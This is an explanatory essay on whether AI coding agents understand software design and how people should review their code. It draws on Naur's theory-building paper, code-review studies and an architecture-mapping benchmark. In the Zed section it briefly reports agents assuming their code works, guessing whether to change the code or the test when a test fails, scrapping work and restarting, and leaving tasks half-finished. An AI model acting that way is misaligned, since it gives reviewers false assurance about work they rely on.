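# Whether AI-written code reflects an understanding of software design, and how people should review it

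## What are software design, coding agents and code review?

Software design is the set of decisions about how to divide a program into parts and which details of each part the others may rely on, along with the reasons for those decisions. Until recently, the person who wrote a piece of code had usually made those decisions or worked with someone who had. Developers increasingly use coding agents to write code. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. The resulting code often runs, but people disagree about whether it reflects any understanding of the surrounding design and how much of it a person should read before it ships. The usual safeguard is code review, a practice programmers developed to check each other's work, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it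 becomes part of the program.

### Design in a small example

Suppose a program monitors a company's servers and warns operators about problems, such as a nearly full disk or a failed backup, from fifty places in its code. In one version, each place prints its warning directly, as in `print("WARNING: disk nearly full")`. In the other, each place calls a shared function, as in `warn("disk nearly full")`, and only that function prints. Both versions produce the same output, so an operator cannot tell them apart, and any test that checks only the output will pass on both.

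Then the operators ask for the time at the start of every warning. With the single function, a programmer changes one line. Without it, the programmer has to find fifty lines, which is hard because one colleague will have written "Warning" in lower case and another will have assembled the message out of pieces. If the programmer misses two, the program still runs but prints those warnings without the time, and nobody notices until a script that sorts the log by time drops them.

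The single function also has drawbacks. A reader has one more thing to look up, and all fifty places rely on it, so a change in how they must call it (adding a severity level, say) could still mean fifty edits. For a script that someone will run once and delete, fifty plain prints are probably better. Whoever writes `warn` is guessing that the format of warnings will change more often than the way the rest of the program calls the function.

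This example illustrates most of the vocabulary of design. A *module* is a part of a program that programmers can treat as a unit, such as the file that holds `warn`. Its *interface* is the part that other code may use, here the name `warn` and the fact that it takes a piece of text. A *dependency* means that one part needs another to work. Fifty places depend on the warning module, which depends on none of them. A *design constraint* is a rule the code must follow, here "no code outside the warning module may print a warning". *Architecture* is design at the largest scale, meaning the main components of a system and the permitted dependencies between them.

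The constraint is the easiest of these to lose. In most programming languages, a newcomer can add a fifty-first warning with a plain `print`. The code will work and pass the tests, but the next change to the warning format will miss it. A team could write an automatic check for this rule, but many design rules are hard to check that way, and the reasons behind them often exist only in people's heads, as part of what the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program.

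### What a coding agent does with a task

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use and a note of the working folder. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in that folder. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model outputs a message with no tool request, so by default the model's output determines when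 the work ends.

Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent product, uses the same loop. *How Claude Code works* divides it into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to decide what to do next, and the user can interrupt at any point.

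If such an agent were asked to add a warning about an overheating processor to the server program above, it would probably search for existing warnings, open a few files, write a similar one and run the tests. Whether it respects the design constraint could then depend on which files the search found.

What an agent can see therefore matters. Claude can open any file in the project folder, and in that sense it "sees your whole project", as Anthropic tells users, but it can take much less into account at one time. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, which has to hold the conversation so far, the files it has read, the output of its commands and its own reply. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) is more careful, explaining that the agent finds its way around by listing folders, searching for strings of text and following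 references from one file to another. It keeps no index of the codebase. Some rival tools do, but Anthropic argues that such indexes go out of date, so a tool may retrieve a function that the team renamed two weeks earlier.

Searching live files avoids the staleness, but it works well only if the agent starts with some information about where to look. A vague search across a billion lines will fill the context window before the work begins. A text search for a common function name can return thousands of matches, or lead the agent to the wrong one of two functions that share a name. Anthropic therefore recommends connecting the agent to a language server, the software that lets a programmer's editor jump from a function's use to its definition. It also recommends writing a short map that describes each top-level folder in one line. Too much context loaded in every session, however, makes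 the agent perform worse. In practice, the agent's view of a large system depends a good deal on how much of the design someone has written down.

Memory is the other limit. When a session nearly fills the context window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, although the user can reopen an old one. The code and its recorded history of changes remain available across sessions, as do a file of instructions that the team writes for the agent and notes that the agent saves for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes load at the start of each session.

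An agent may not follow its instructions or notes. Anthropic states that Claude treats both as context rather than as enforced configuration, and it recommends a hook for any rule that must hold every time. A hook is a script that can block an action whatever the model decides. Writing "always use `warn`" in the instruction file makes the agent more likely to do so. If nobody writes the rule down, the agent has to infer it from the code again in each new session.

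These descriptions come from the two companies that sell the agents. Both know the mechanics first-hand, their accounts agree, and OpenAI publishes the source code of its harness. Anthropic also says that its models "understand your code", but that claim goes beyond the mechanics, and nothing in the loop shows that they do.

People can also use the same agent in very different ways. In *Agentic Programming* (May 2026), Martin Fowler, a programmer who has written about software design for decades, distinguishes two of them. In *vibe coding*, people build software by prompting a model, without looking at the code, and forget that the code exists. In *agentic programming*, they direct agents that write the code but still care about the code and often review it in detail. Fowler separates both from the older use of language models as elaborate autocomplete inside an editor. The distinction depends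 on what the person does, so someone may well switch between the two several times in an afternoon, or slip from one into the other when tired. Fowler says only that agentic programmers "often" review the code in detail, which leaves open how much reading is enough.

### Pull requests, and where review came from

Programmers on a shared codebase rarely edit the main copy directly. They submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can check before anyone merges it. Reviewers see it as a diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, set out the routine at Google, where a change goes through five steps:

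1. The author edits the code and creates a change.
2. The author looks over the diff, together with the results of automatic checks, and sends it to one or more reviewers.
3. The reviewers read the diff and attach comments to particular lines.
4. The author answers each comment, either by revising the code or by replying.
5. The reviewers approve, with the abbreviation LGTM, for "looks good to me".

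A diff can hide design problems because it shows only the changed lines and a little of the code around them. A fifty-first warning written with `print` looks sensible in a diff, and only a reviewer who already knows about `warn` will object.

Code review was much more formal when it began. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the inspection meetings that IBM had introduced. About four people took part: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each person first studied the documents alone. At a design inspection, a reader, usually the coder, then talked the group through the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because people found fewer errors after that. Fagan limited the meeting to finding errors, with no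 redesign or search for solutions. The author worked out the solutions afterwards, overseen by the moderator.

Fagan also measured the results of inspections. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, with inspections of both the design and the code. The inspections caught 82% of all the errors found by the end of six months of use; unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test caught the rest. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with an automated estimate of 62. This is one modest program, and Fagan warned that the IBM figures, too, might not apply to every situation. Fagan's counting method is still worth remembering because it included the errors that inspectors missed as well as those they caught.

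Few organisations kept up the meetings, which were slow and required everyone to be free at once. Sadowski and colleagues describe how open-source projects, whose contributors seldom shared a building, had people send changes to mailing lists for comment. Companies built web tools for reviewing changes, and GitHub popularised the pull request. By the time of the Google study, the company's reviews had become very light. Among about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median time for the whole process was less than four hours. Over 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions.

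### What review turned out to be for

Fagan's only purpose was to find errors, but later programmers gave more reasons for reviewing code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was still the most common reason, ranked first by 44% of the programmers. For another 39%, the top reason was improving the code without correcting a fault, for example by making it more readable or consistent or by removing dead code. People also wanted to hear about better solutions, learn from each other, keep the team aware of changes, and make sure that more than one person knew each part of the system.

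At Google, the employee who introduced code review told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand; catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Expectations also depend on who is reviewing whom. According to a reader's notes on the study, *Modern code review*, reviews by a project lead or for a new team member serve to educate and maintain norms, reviews between established teammates serve to educate and prevent accidents, and reviews by another team protect that team's code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, summarizes the literature as giving four purposes: finding defects, enforcing conventions, passing on knowledge, and building a shared awareness of the codebase as it changes. The list omits the search for better solutions, which is arguably the purpose closest to design.

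Reviewers found fewer defects than they had hoped. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 78 (14%) concerned a defect. Of those, 65 pointed to small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and six concerned high-level problems. Programmers and managers had hoped for more insight into design. One senior developer recalled colleagues commenting on formatting while missing security problems or faults in the data model. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar results from Microsoft's data, where about 15% of comments indicated a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability.

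*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that their title overstates their numbers. The share of comments that concern defects doesn't show what share of defects reviewers catch. If 15 of 100 comments are about bugs, the reviewers may have caught 15 bugs out of 16 or 15 out of 300. To find out which, researchers have to count the bugs that got through, as Fagan did but the studies that sorted comments did not. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only threads with at least two comments, so their sample would omit a lone "off by one here" that the author fixed without replying. In Google's survey, only 2 of 44 respondents said that the comments on their latest change had found a bug, but each was describing a single change, and most changes at Google were small. All 44 called review valuable overall.

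The finding about depth seems more reliable, because the interviews give a reason for it. Understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing, and the programmers rated defect-finding as the purpose that demanded the most understanding. Most (82%) said that reviewers who knew the files gave a different kind of feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that programmers found a third of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and two thirds by the reviewer's third time reviewing it. The share of useful comments fell when a change touched twenty files or more. Reviewers who were puzzled by the description of a change asked its author, and Bacchelli and Bird heard that they did so in person 20 to 40% of the time.

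All of this evidence is about people reviewing other people's code. Fagan's comes from the 1970s and the rest from roughly 2012 to 2016, before coding agents existed, when whoever wrote a change was a colleague who could explain it and would learn from the comments. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, argues that coding agents have made the purposes of review a practical matter. Handing review over to machines would look inevitable if it existed only to find defects, but the case is much less clear if review is also how a team comes to know its own system. Any assessment of Monperrus's proposal to end compulsory human review therefore has to consider the team's knowledge as well as bugs.

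People arguing about agent-written code tend to mix up three questions. The first is what the agent understands. When it follows a rule to write `warn` instead of `print`, it may have grasped the reason for the rule or copied the nearest example. The second is what design is for, now that an agent can make fifty edits in a minute. That speed weakens the original case for putting repeated code in a single function, though the agent still has to find all fifty places. The third is what people must check. Someone's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. For example, a developer may believe that agents understand design very well and still insist that a colleague read every change, because somebody on the team has to know how the system works when it fails. A throwaway script may go unread even by a developer who believes that agents understand nothing.

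## Can a language model hold a theory of a program?

People who say that agents write code without understanding it often rely on *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called that knowledge a theory and treated the code and its documentation as by-products. He was arguing against managers who saw programmers as replaceable parts of a production line. Programmers began to apply the paper to coding agents forty years later.

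### Two teams with the same documents

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A had written a good compiler for one programming language. Group B had to write one for a slightly larger language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B then worked out how to add the new language features and sent its proposals to group A to check.

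In several major cases, Group B's proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group B wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design.

With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but many kinds of shapeless additions had made it useless.

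In a second case, a program of about 200,000 lines monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They relied on their memory and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the installation programmers solved easily.

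Both stories are anecdotes about events that Naur either witnessed or heard about from people who had. Later in the paper, he complains that nobody had tested programming methods with controlled experiments, and the same objection applies to the compiler story. Still, programmers tend to recognise the story, and Sweigart (2025), in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, found its lesson almost too obvious to state.

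### What it means to have the theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano, and denied that the second is just a form of the first. One of Ryle's arguments, which Naur repeats, is a regress. If acting intelligently always meant following a rule, people would need a second rule for following the first one well, a third for following the second, and so on without end. At some point a person must be able to act well without consulting a further rule.

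Someone who has a theory, in this sense, can do certain things and also explain them, answer questions about them and argue about them. Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have the theory until they can also see how it applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise similar cases. Naur thought that nobody could define the similarity between such cases with rules, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.

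A programmer who has the theory of a program therefore has three abilities:

1. They can explain how the program matches the world. For any part of the code, they can say what it handles, and for any relevant event in the world, they can say where the code deals with it.
2. They can justify each part of the program. Their reasons may include design rules, but someone still has to judge that a given rule applies here, and Naur thought that this judgement rests in the end on direct intuition.
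3. They can respond well to a request for change, because they see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

Group B lacked the last of these. As Naur points out, many different edits can produce the same behaviour, and only someone who has the theory can tell whether an edit extends the design or merely adds code on top of it. The fifty-first warning written with a plain `print` is a small example of the latter.

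Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. He argued that newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who already have it, much as they would learn an instrument. He called recovering it from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", so he thought a new team would usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

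### The argument that models produce only code

Several programmers have concluded from this that a language model cannot do a programmer's job. Their versions differ, but put together they make the following argument:

1. Changing a large program well requires its theory.
2. Nobody can put the whole theory into text, whether as code or as documentation.
3. People acquire the theory only by working on the program.
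4. A language model doesn't do that work. It learns from text that other people's work has left behind, and it takes in the program as more text.
5. A model therefore has no theory of the program, and any appearance of one is an illusion.
6. Models therefore produce only code, and a person has to supply the theory.

The fullest version comes from Dave (2025), a programmer who gives only a first name, in the essay *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*. Dave accepts that models seem able to explain programs and answer questions about them, but replies that "the appearance of a thing is not the thing". Dave quotes a passage in which Ryle compares a theory to a farmer's path. The farmer digs and rolls the ground to make the path, then strolls up and down it. Dave infers that the text people produce while making a theory can never be the theory itself. Dave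 writes that models could replace programmers only if they built theories in Ryle's sense or if Naur were wrong about programming, and bets against both.

An unnamed developer with eight years' experience goes further in e4b4.eu's *The Fundamental Misunderstanding Fueling the AI Coding Hype*, calling agents "ontologically incapable" of replacing developers. On that view, the obstacle is what a model is, so progress won't remove it. *Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (2025) similarly describes "think" and "reason" as words that people project onto the software.

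Rinaudo's blog post, also titled *Programming as Theory Building*, compares model output to outsourced software that is dead on delivery because nobody who has its theory comes with it. Rinaudo would revise that verdict for a model that could answer questions about its code, explain its design decisions and make changes consistent with the theory. These are close to Naur's three abilities, so Rinaudo treats whether a model can hold a theory as a question of fact. Rinaudo thought such models were a very long way off.

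*Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without discussing what goes on inside a model. It starts from Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, which argues that the hard part of software is designing the interlocking concepts, and that writing them out as code is comparatively easy. If so, a tool that only speeds up the writing can't save much time. But this applies to agents only if they do none of the designing, which is the point in dispute.

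### Zed's version, and the models that came after

*Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, published by the code editor company Zed in August 2025, gives a more practical version of the argument. It says good engineers work in a loop. They form a mental model of what the program should do, write some code, form a second mental model of what the code actually does, and compare the two. Where the two differ, they change either the code or the requirements. It argues that language models cannot hold both mental models clearly enough to compare them.

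The evidence was that models at the time assumed their code worked, guessed whether to fix the code or the test when a test failed, and deleted everything and started again when they got stuck. Zed blamed this on models failing to notice missing information, giving too much weight to the most recent text, and inventing details. In *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, Nielsen writes that people using a model keep adding context until it produces a solution, whereas a person thinking a problem through revises and simplifies their picture of it.

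Zed's 2025 post said that for anything non-trivial, models could not keep enough context straight to reach a working solution. Zed was wise to hedge the claim with "for now" and "beyond a certain complexity", because it is no longer true. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Engineers still approve that code, so the figure doesn't show that agents can work alone, but a good part of the code must be non-trivial. Zed's own developers now use agents too. Zed's later post, *On Programming with Agents*, makes the narrower complaint that agents are poor at noticing their own uncertainty, so they push on when the situation is unclear or leave tasks half-finished. Zed still holds that models "automate typing, not thinking".

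One experiment comes close to directly testing the claim about mental models. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two mid-sized open models as coding agents on 1,231 tasks from real codebases, collecting 22,714 runs. During each run they recorded the model's hidden state, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers alone whether the program passed its tests at that moment. Given one moment when the program passed and one when it failed, the best probe identified the passing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes predicted the results of later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps before the agent made them.

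Whether code passes its tests depends on both what the code should do and what it does, so the result counts against the claim that models hold nothing like Zed's comparison. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the hidden state also carries the task and the conversation so far, and a probe might pick up a test result that the agent has just read, or signs that the task is easy. A probe also can't show that the agent uses the information. The four properties that Silva and colleagues tested all concern whether the code works: whether it parses, passes its tests, fails fewer tests than before, or breaks something that used to work. Group B's patches could have done well on all four.

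### Is an apparent theory an illusion?

When Dave's essay came up on the forum Hacker News, a reader called n4r9 objected that anyone who calls a model's apparent theory an illusion should also explain why it isn't one in people. Ryle's own philosophy strengthens this objection. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Ryle saw a conceptual link between words about the mind and what people openly do and say, and thought it misleading to picture the mind as a place where thinking happens. On this view, a programmer's theory of a program is the ability to explain it, justify its parts and change it well, reliably and across many cases, rather than something separate that lies behind that ability.

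Dave therefore uses Ryle's definition but drops it at the crucial step. If an agent passed all three of Naur's tests, Dave would need a further argument to call the result an illusion. Ryle's image of the farmer's path doesn't supply that argument, since he used it to contrast building a theory with going over a theory one already has. The passage doesn't restrict who or what can build a theory.

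One could also argue that agents pass the tests only by recalling similar programs, and will fail on unfamiliar ones. Ryle could accept this argument, because a few good answers don't add up to an ability, and people can check it by experiment. Alternatively, one could argue that understanding requires something besides ability, such as consciousness or a living brain. Naur later leaned this way. In a 2005 lecture quoted in Communications of the ACM, he said that human thinking depends on the plasticity of the nervous system, and that computers "have no plastic elements". But that is a claim about how thinking works, and the 1985 paper describes a theory in terms of what its owner can do.

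The post on e4b4.eu is more consistent here, despite the word "ontologically", because it denies each of the three abilities. It says that models don't reliably meet real-world demands, that they arbitrarily abandon or defend a design decision when someone challenges it, and that they add duplicate code instead of reusing existing code. These are the right objections to make because each could turn out to be false.

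### One request and three tests

Suppose the function `warn` in the server-monitoring program prints a message once, when a problem begins. Every night the backup slows the servers for about ten minutes, which would set off false alarms, so `warn` holds any message that arises during the backup and prints it afterwards only if the problem is still there. The operators now want no warnings about a server while a technician is repairing it.

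There is a standard way to silence alerts, which is to keep a list of servers and leave the function early:

```python
if server in under_repair:
    return
```

This works, and it will pass a test that checks for silence during a repair. But `warn` prints only once per problem, so if a disk fills up during the repair and stays full, the operators are never told. A programmer with the theory would notice that a repair resembles the backup, because in both cases the operators don't need a warning at the time but do need to know about any problem that outlasts the interruption. The programmer would therefore extend the existing hold to cover repairs. They would also notice that a repair, unlike a backup, ends only when somebody says it has, and would ask the operators who will do that.

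| Ability | Question or request | Answer that could come from a common pattern | Answer that shows a grasp of this program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | What is the hold during backups for? | It cuts down noise during scheduled maintenance. | The backup slows the servers and trips the checks. If the backup stopped slowing them, the hold would have no use. |
| Justify | Why hold messages instead of dropping them? | Dropping alerts can lose important information. | `warn` prints once per problem, so a dropped message never comes back. If it repeated every minute, dropping would be fine. |
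| Change | Silence servers under repair. | Add a list and return early. | Extend the hold, and ask who marks a repair as finished. |

The answers in the third column would suit almost any monitoring program. In the last column, the agent commits to what would happen if the facts were different, which the questioner can check. They can rewrite `warn` to repeat every minute, ask again, and see whether the answer changes. They can also insist, wrongly, that dropping messages would be simpler and just as safe, and if the agent agrees straight away, it had no justification to begin with.

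Even a good answer could come from memory if the model has seen the program before. Sweigart gave two versions of ChatGPT a 170-line game with meaningless short names for all its variables and functions, and both correctly identified it as a memory puzzle. But the game's source code had been online for years, so they may have recognised it. Sweigart says a model can "sort of" have a theory of a program, and counts the repeated attempts that models need even on small programs as evidence against. That evidence seems weak, because people need repeated attempts too. A fairer test would use private code with an unusual feature that makes the standard answer wrong, like the single printing here.

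Recall can be part of understanding. Naur wrote that the quality of a programmer's theory depends to a large extent on how well they know model solutions to typical problems. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) argues that Ryle confused doing something successfully without paying attention with failing because one wasn't paying attention. An agent does nothing wrong by using a stock solution where it fits. The early `return` is a sign of missing theory because the solution doesn't fit and the agent failed to notice.

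Some questions about a program have no answer in its code. For example, the backup hold may exist because an operator complained six years ago. If an agent says that the code doesn't give the reason and suggests asking the operators, it has done as well as any newcomer could.

### A theory that lasts one session

Goedecke's *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* accepts Naur's view that programmers produce a theory of the program, but argues that agents can produce one too. Agents make working changes to codebases, which would be odd if every such change needed a theory and they had none. Goedecke admits that this isn't conclusive, since an agent might rely on patterns from its training data, or on a theory of one small area that is good enough until too many changes made this way accumulate.

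The logs of agents at work are better evidence. They are full of hypotheses about how the system behaves, attempts to test them, and revisions. A model could have learned to write this way without the hypotheses affecting its work, but debugging provides an outside check, which is whether the bug goes away. Goedecke often races one or more agents to find a fault, and sometimes loses. He has some sympathy with the philosophical worry about whether the theory behind an agent's win is "real" or a synthetic equivalent, but doesn't think it matters in practice.

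Goedecke's experience with agents also shows the limits of these theories. Goedecke estimates that about 80% of what the agents produce doesn't fit the wider system, and only about 10% ends up in a pull request. Goedecke finds agents good at ordinary web applications and other common kinds of program, and can believe that they struggle with very unusual ones. These are one developer's impressions, and the success rate depends on the model and on how demanding the developer is.

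Goedecke thinks the larger problem is that agents can't keep the theories they build. The technical reason, given in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026), is that a coding session doesn't change the model, so any continuity has to come from text. Burke concludes that if Naur is right and the theory lives in people's heads, the programmer has to build and keep all of it. Burke's conclusion seems right about the long term, but it doesn't show that an agent has no theory during a session, when the files it has read and its test results are all in its context.

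In Naur's terms, a program that only agents maintain dies at the end of every session, and the next agent has to revive it. Naur advised against revival because it is slow and frustrating for people, and because the new theory will probably differ from the old one and clash with the existing code. An agent can rebuild a theory in minutes, so slowness matters much less, but the risk of a mismatch recurs with every session. One agent may treat the backup hold as a general way to handle planned interruptions, while the next treats it as a special case for backups and builds something separate for repairs.

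Reviewers also have no author to question once an agent's session ends, as *Agentic process evidence* points out. They can ask a new agent why `warn` holds its messages, but it will infer an answer from the code and notes, just as the reviewers could. The developer who gave the agent its task may know more, though Goedecke concedes that people who delegate the coding understand the system in less detail.

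Goedecke expects the next big improvement to come from agents that keep their theories longer, either by updating their own weights or by working in a context long enough to hold weeks of changes. Until then, an agent can pass what it learns in one session to the next only as text, and Naur denied that text could convey a theory.

### Can people write a theory down?

Many of Naur's admirers reject this part of the paper. Sweigart thinks that documentation usually fails because organisations neglect it once the software works, and that good documentation could prepare a new programmer without a mentor. Burke cites an older alternative, Donald Knuth's literate programming, in which the programmer writes code and explanation together as an essay for human readers. Rinaudo also found Naur's claim weak at first, but came to accept it after thinking about snowboarding, which nobody learns from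 a book without a lot of practice.

Naur's compiler example is awkward for him, because group A's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B neglected. Dominic Fox's essay *Holding A Theory* argues that group B had the information but couldn't tell which parts of it mattered. Naur could reply that being able to tell what matters is the theory. Fox, unlike Naur, thinks better writing could have supplied what group B lacked. If a compiler offers simple ways to add features, he argues, someone should be able to describe those ways, and perhaps build them into the code so that they guide newcomers in the right direction. He finds that language models, like group B, extend programs in odd ways when nothing guides them, but are inhumanly good at following any traces of the theory in the code.

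The philosophical argument for the impossibility also proves less than Naur wanted. Ryle's regress shows that no set of rules can supply the ability to apply rules, but readers who already have that ability may still learn a great deal from a page of explanation. People's inability to state something as rules also doesn't show that a machine can't learn it. Naur's examples included recognising faces and tunes, and phones now do both after training on examples, without anyone spelling out the criteria. Philosophers still disagree about Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. According to *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson restarted the debate in 2001 by arguing that knowing how is a form of knowing that.

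*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) takes the position furthest from Naur's. Monperrus argues that the theory has to be mainly in the code because agents can't carry it from one session to the next. Any part of the theory that is in the code can also be inspected and tested, unlike a theory in somebody's head. But agents needing the theory to be in the code doesn't show that it can be put there. Monperrus accepts that the reasons behind a choice can't be executed. They have to go into comments and names, and running the program doesn't check whether a comment is true.

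Even the testable part often goes untested. In a personal workspace, Monperrus found 41 repositories that agents had written entirely, and 33 of them had no test suite.

How much this matters depends on which part of the theory is involved. For the backup hold, a single comment would convey most of what an agent needs to know: "`warn` prints once per problem, so a message dropped here is lost for good." An agent that read it would have a good reason to avoid the early `return`. A comment is much less likely to help with a demand that nobody foresaw, and Naur was mostly concerned with such demands. For cases in between, we would need to know how well a newcomer does with good notes compared with poor ones, and we can't learn that from the compiler story.

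### Questions of fact and questions of meaning

The claim that changing a large program well requires having its theory (premise 1) is empirical if "well" means something measurable, such as how few faults later changes introduce. But Naur makes the claim partly true by definition. He says that qualities like simplicity and good structure make sense only in terms of the program's theory, which rules out in advance a well-structured program that its maintainers don't understand.

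Premise 2, that nobody can write the whole theory down, is a philosophical claim if "the whole" includes the ability to use what one reads. But nobody needs the whole theory for a given change, and experiments could test how much of it the available text can convey. Someone could repeat the compiler case as an experiment with agents as group B, vary the documentation, and have the original authors judge the agents' proposals.

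Whether people learn a program only by working on it (premise 3) is also a factual question. The claim that models don't do such work (premise 4) is more accurate for a model in training than for a coding agent. An agent edits the program, runs it, sees what breaks and tries again, which is much of what a new programmer does in the first month. Anyone who still says that this isn't work on the program needs to explain what is missing. One possibility is contact with the people who use the software, which Naur would have stressed and which an agent usually gets only second-hand.

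The claim of illusion (premise 5) remains, and it depends more than the others on what "understand" means. If understanding is an ability, as Ryle thought, agents have it to the extent that they pass tests like the three above, and they may have it for a web application but not for an unusual compiler. If understanding requires an inner life, no test of code will show whether agents have it, and a team could accept that they understand nothing and still trust them to extend the backup hold correctly. Researchers can measure only the ability, and they have begun to do so. *Theory of Code Space* (2026), for instance, tests whether agents understand a codebase's architecture.

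## How accurately do agents map a codebase's architecture?

The first of Naur's three abilities is to explain how a program's parts relate to the world and to each other. A small part of that ability is mapping the code, which means stating which files depend on which and which design constraints the code follows. A map leaves out the reasons for the design, so it is much less than a theory, but researchers can check whether it is correct. In March 2026, Grigory Sapunov published *Theory of Code Space*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) that tests how well agents produce such maps.

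### Twenty actions in an unfamiliar program

Sapunov wrote a generator that produces Python programs of 27 to 30 files. It records the correct map of each program while building it, and none of the programs can have been in a model's training data. Each program is a pipeline that passes data through six to eight processing stages. The stages have uninformative file names such as `mod_a.py`, and a few leftover files play no part in the pipeline.

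The agent can take up to 20 actions, each of which opens a file, searches for text or reads the short description of one function. A search returns only locations, so the agent has to open a file to see its code. After every three actions, the harness prompts the agent for its current map in a fixed format, covering the components, their dependencies, the constraints and any unexplored regions. These prompts don't count toward the 20 actions.

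The programs contain four kinds of dependency. About 67% are imports, where a file names another file in an `import` statement. Another 17% are calls, where one file runs a function from another. In about 9%, a settings file lists the stages by name and a registry file loads them, so no import statement mentions them. In the remaining 7%, one file's output becomes another's input. A reader who only follows imports would therefore miss roughly a third of the dependencies.

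Each program also has 15 or 16 planted constraints. One is that the stages may not import each other directly, the same sort of rule as "no code outside the warning module may print a warning".

### Half the map, and nearly all of it right

A map's precision is the share of the dependencies it includes that are real, and its recall is the share of the real dependencies that it includes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.502. In a program with 70 dependencies, that means finding about 35, missing the other 35, and including about one that doesn't exist.

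F1 combines the two figures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. An agent that reported only one of 70 dependencies, and got it right, would have perfect precision but almost no recall. The ordinary average of the two would be about 0.51, but the F1 would be 0.03.

Sapunov ran six models, along with simple scripts that open files by a fixed rule and extract the imports automatically. These are the averages over three programs:

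| Agent or script | Precision | Recall | F1, dependencies | F1, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 | 0.778 |
| Script: settings files first, then imports | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Script: files at random | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 | 0.517 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 | 0.423 |
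| Script: follow imports from file to file | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.125 |

Four of the six models did worse than a script that opened files at random. The results don't show which of the top two models is better, because each ran only once on each program and the gap between them was smaller than the variation in their scores from program to program.

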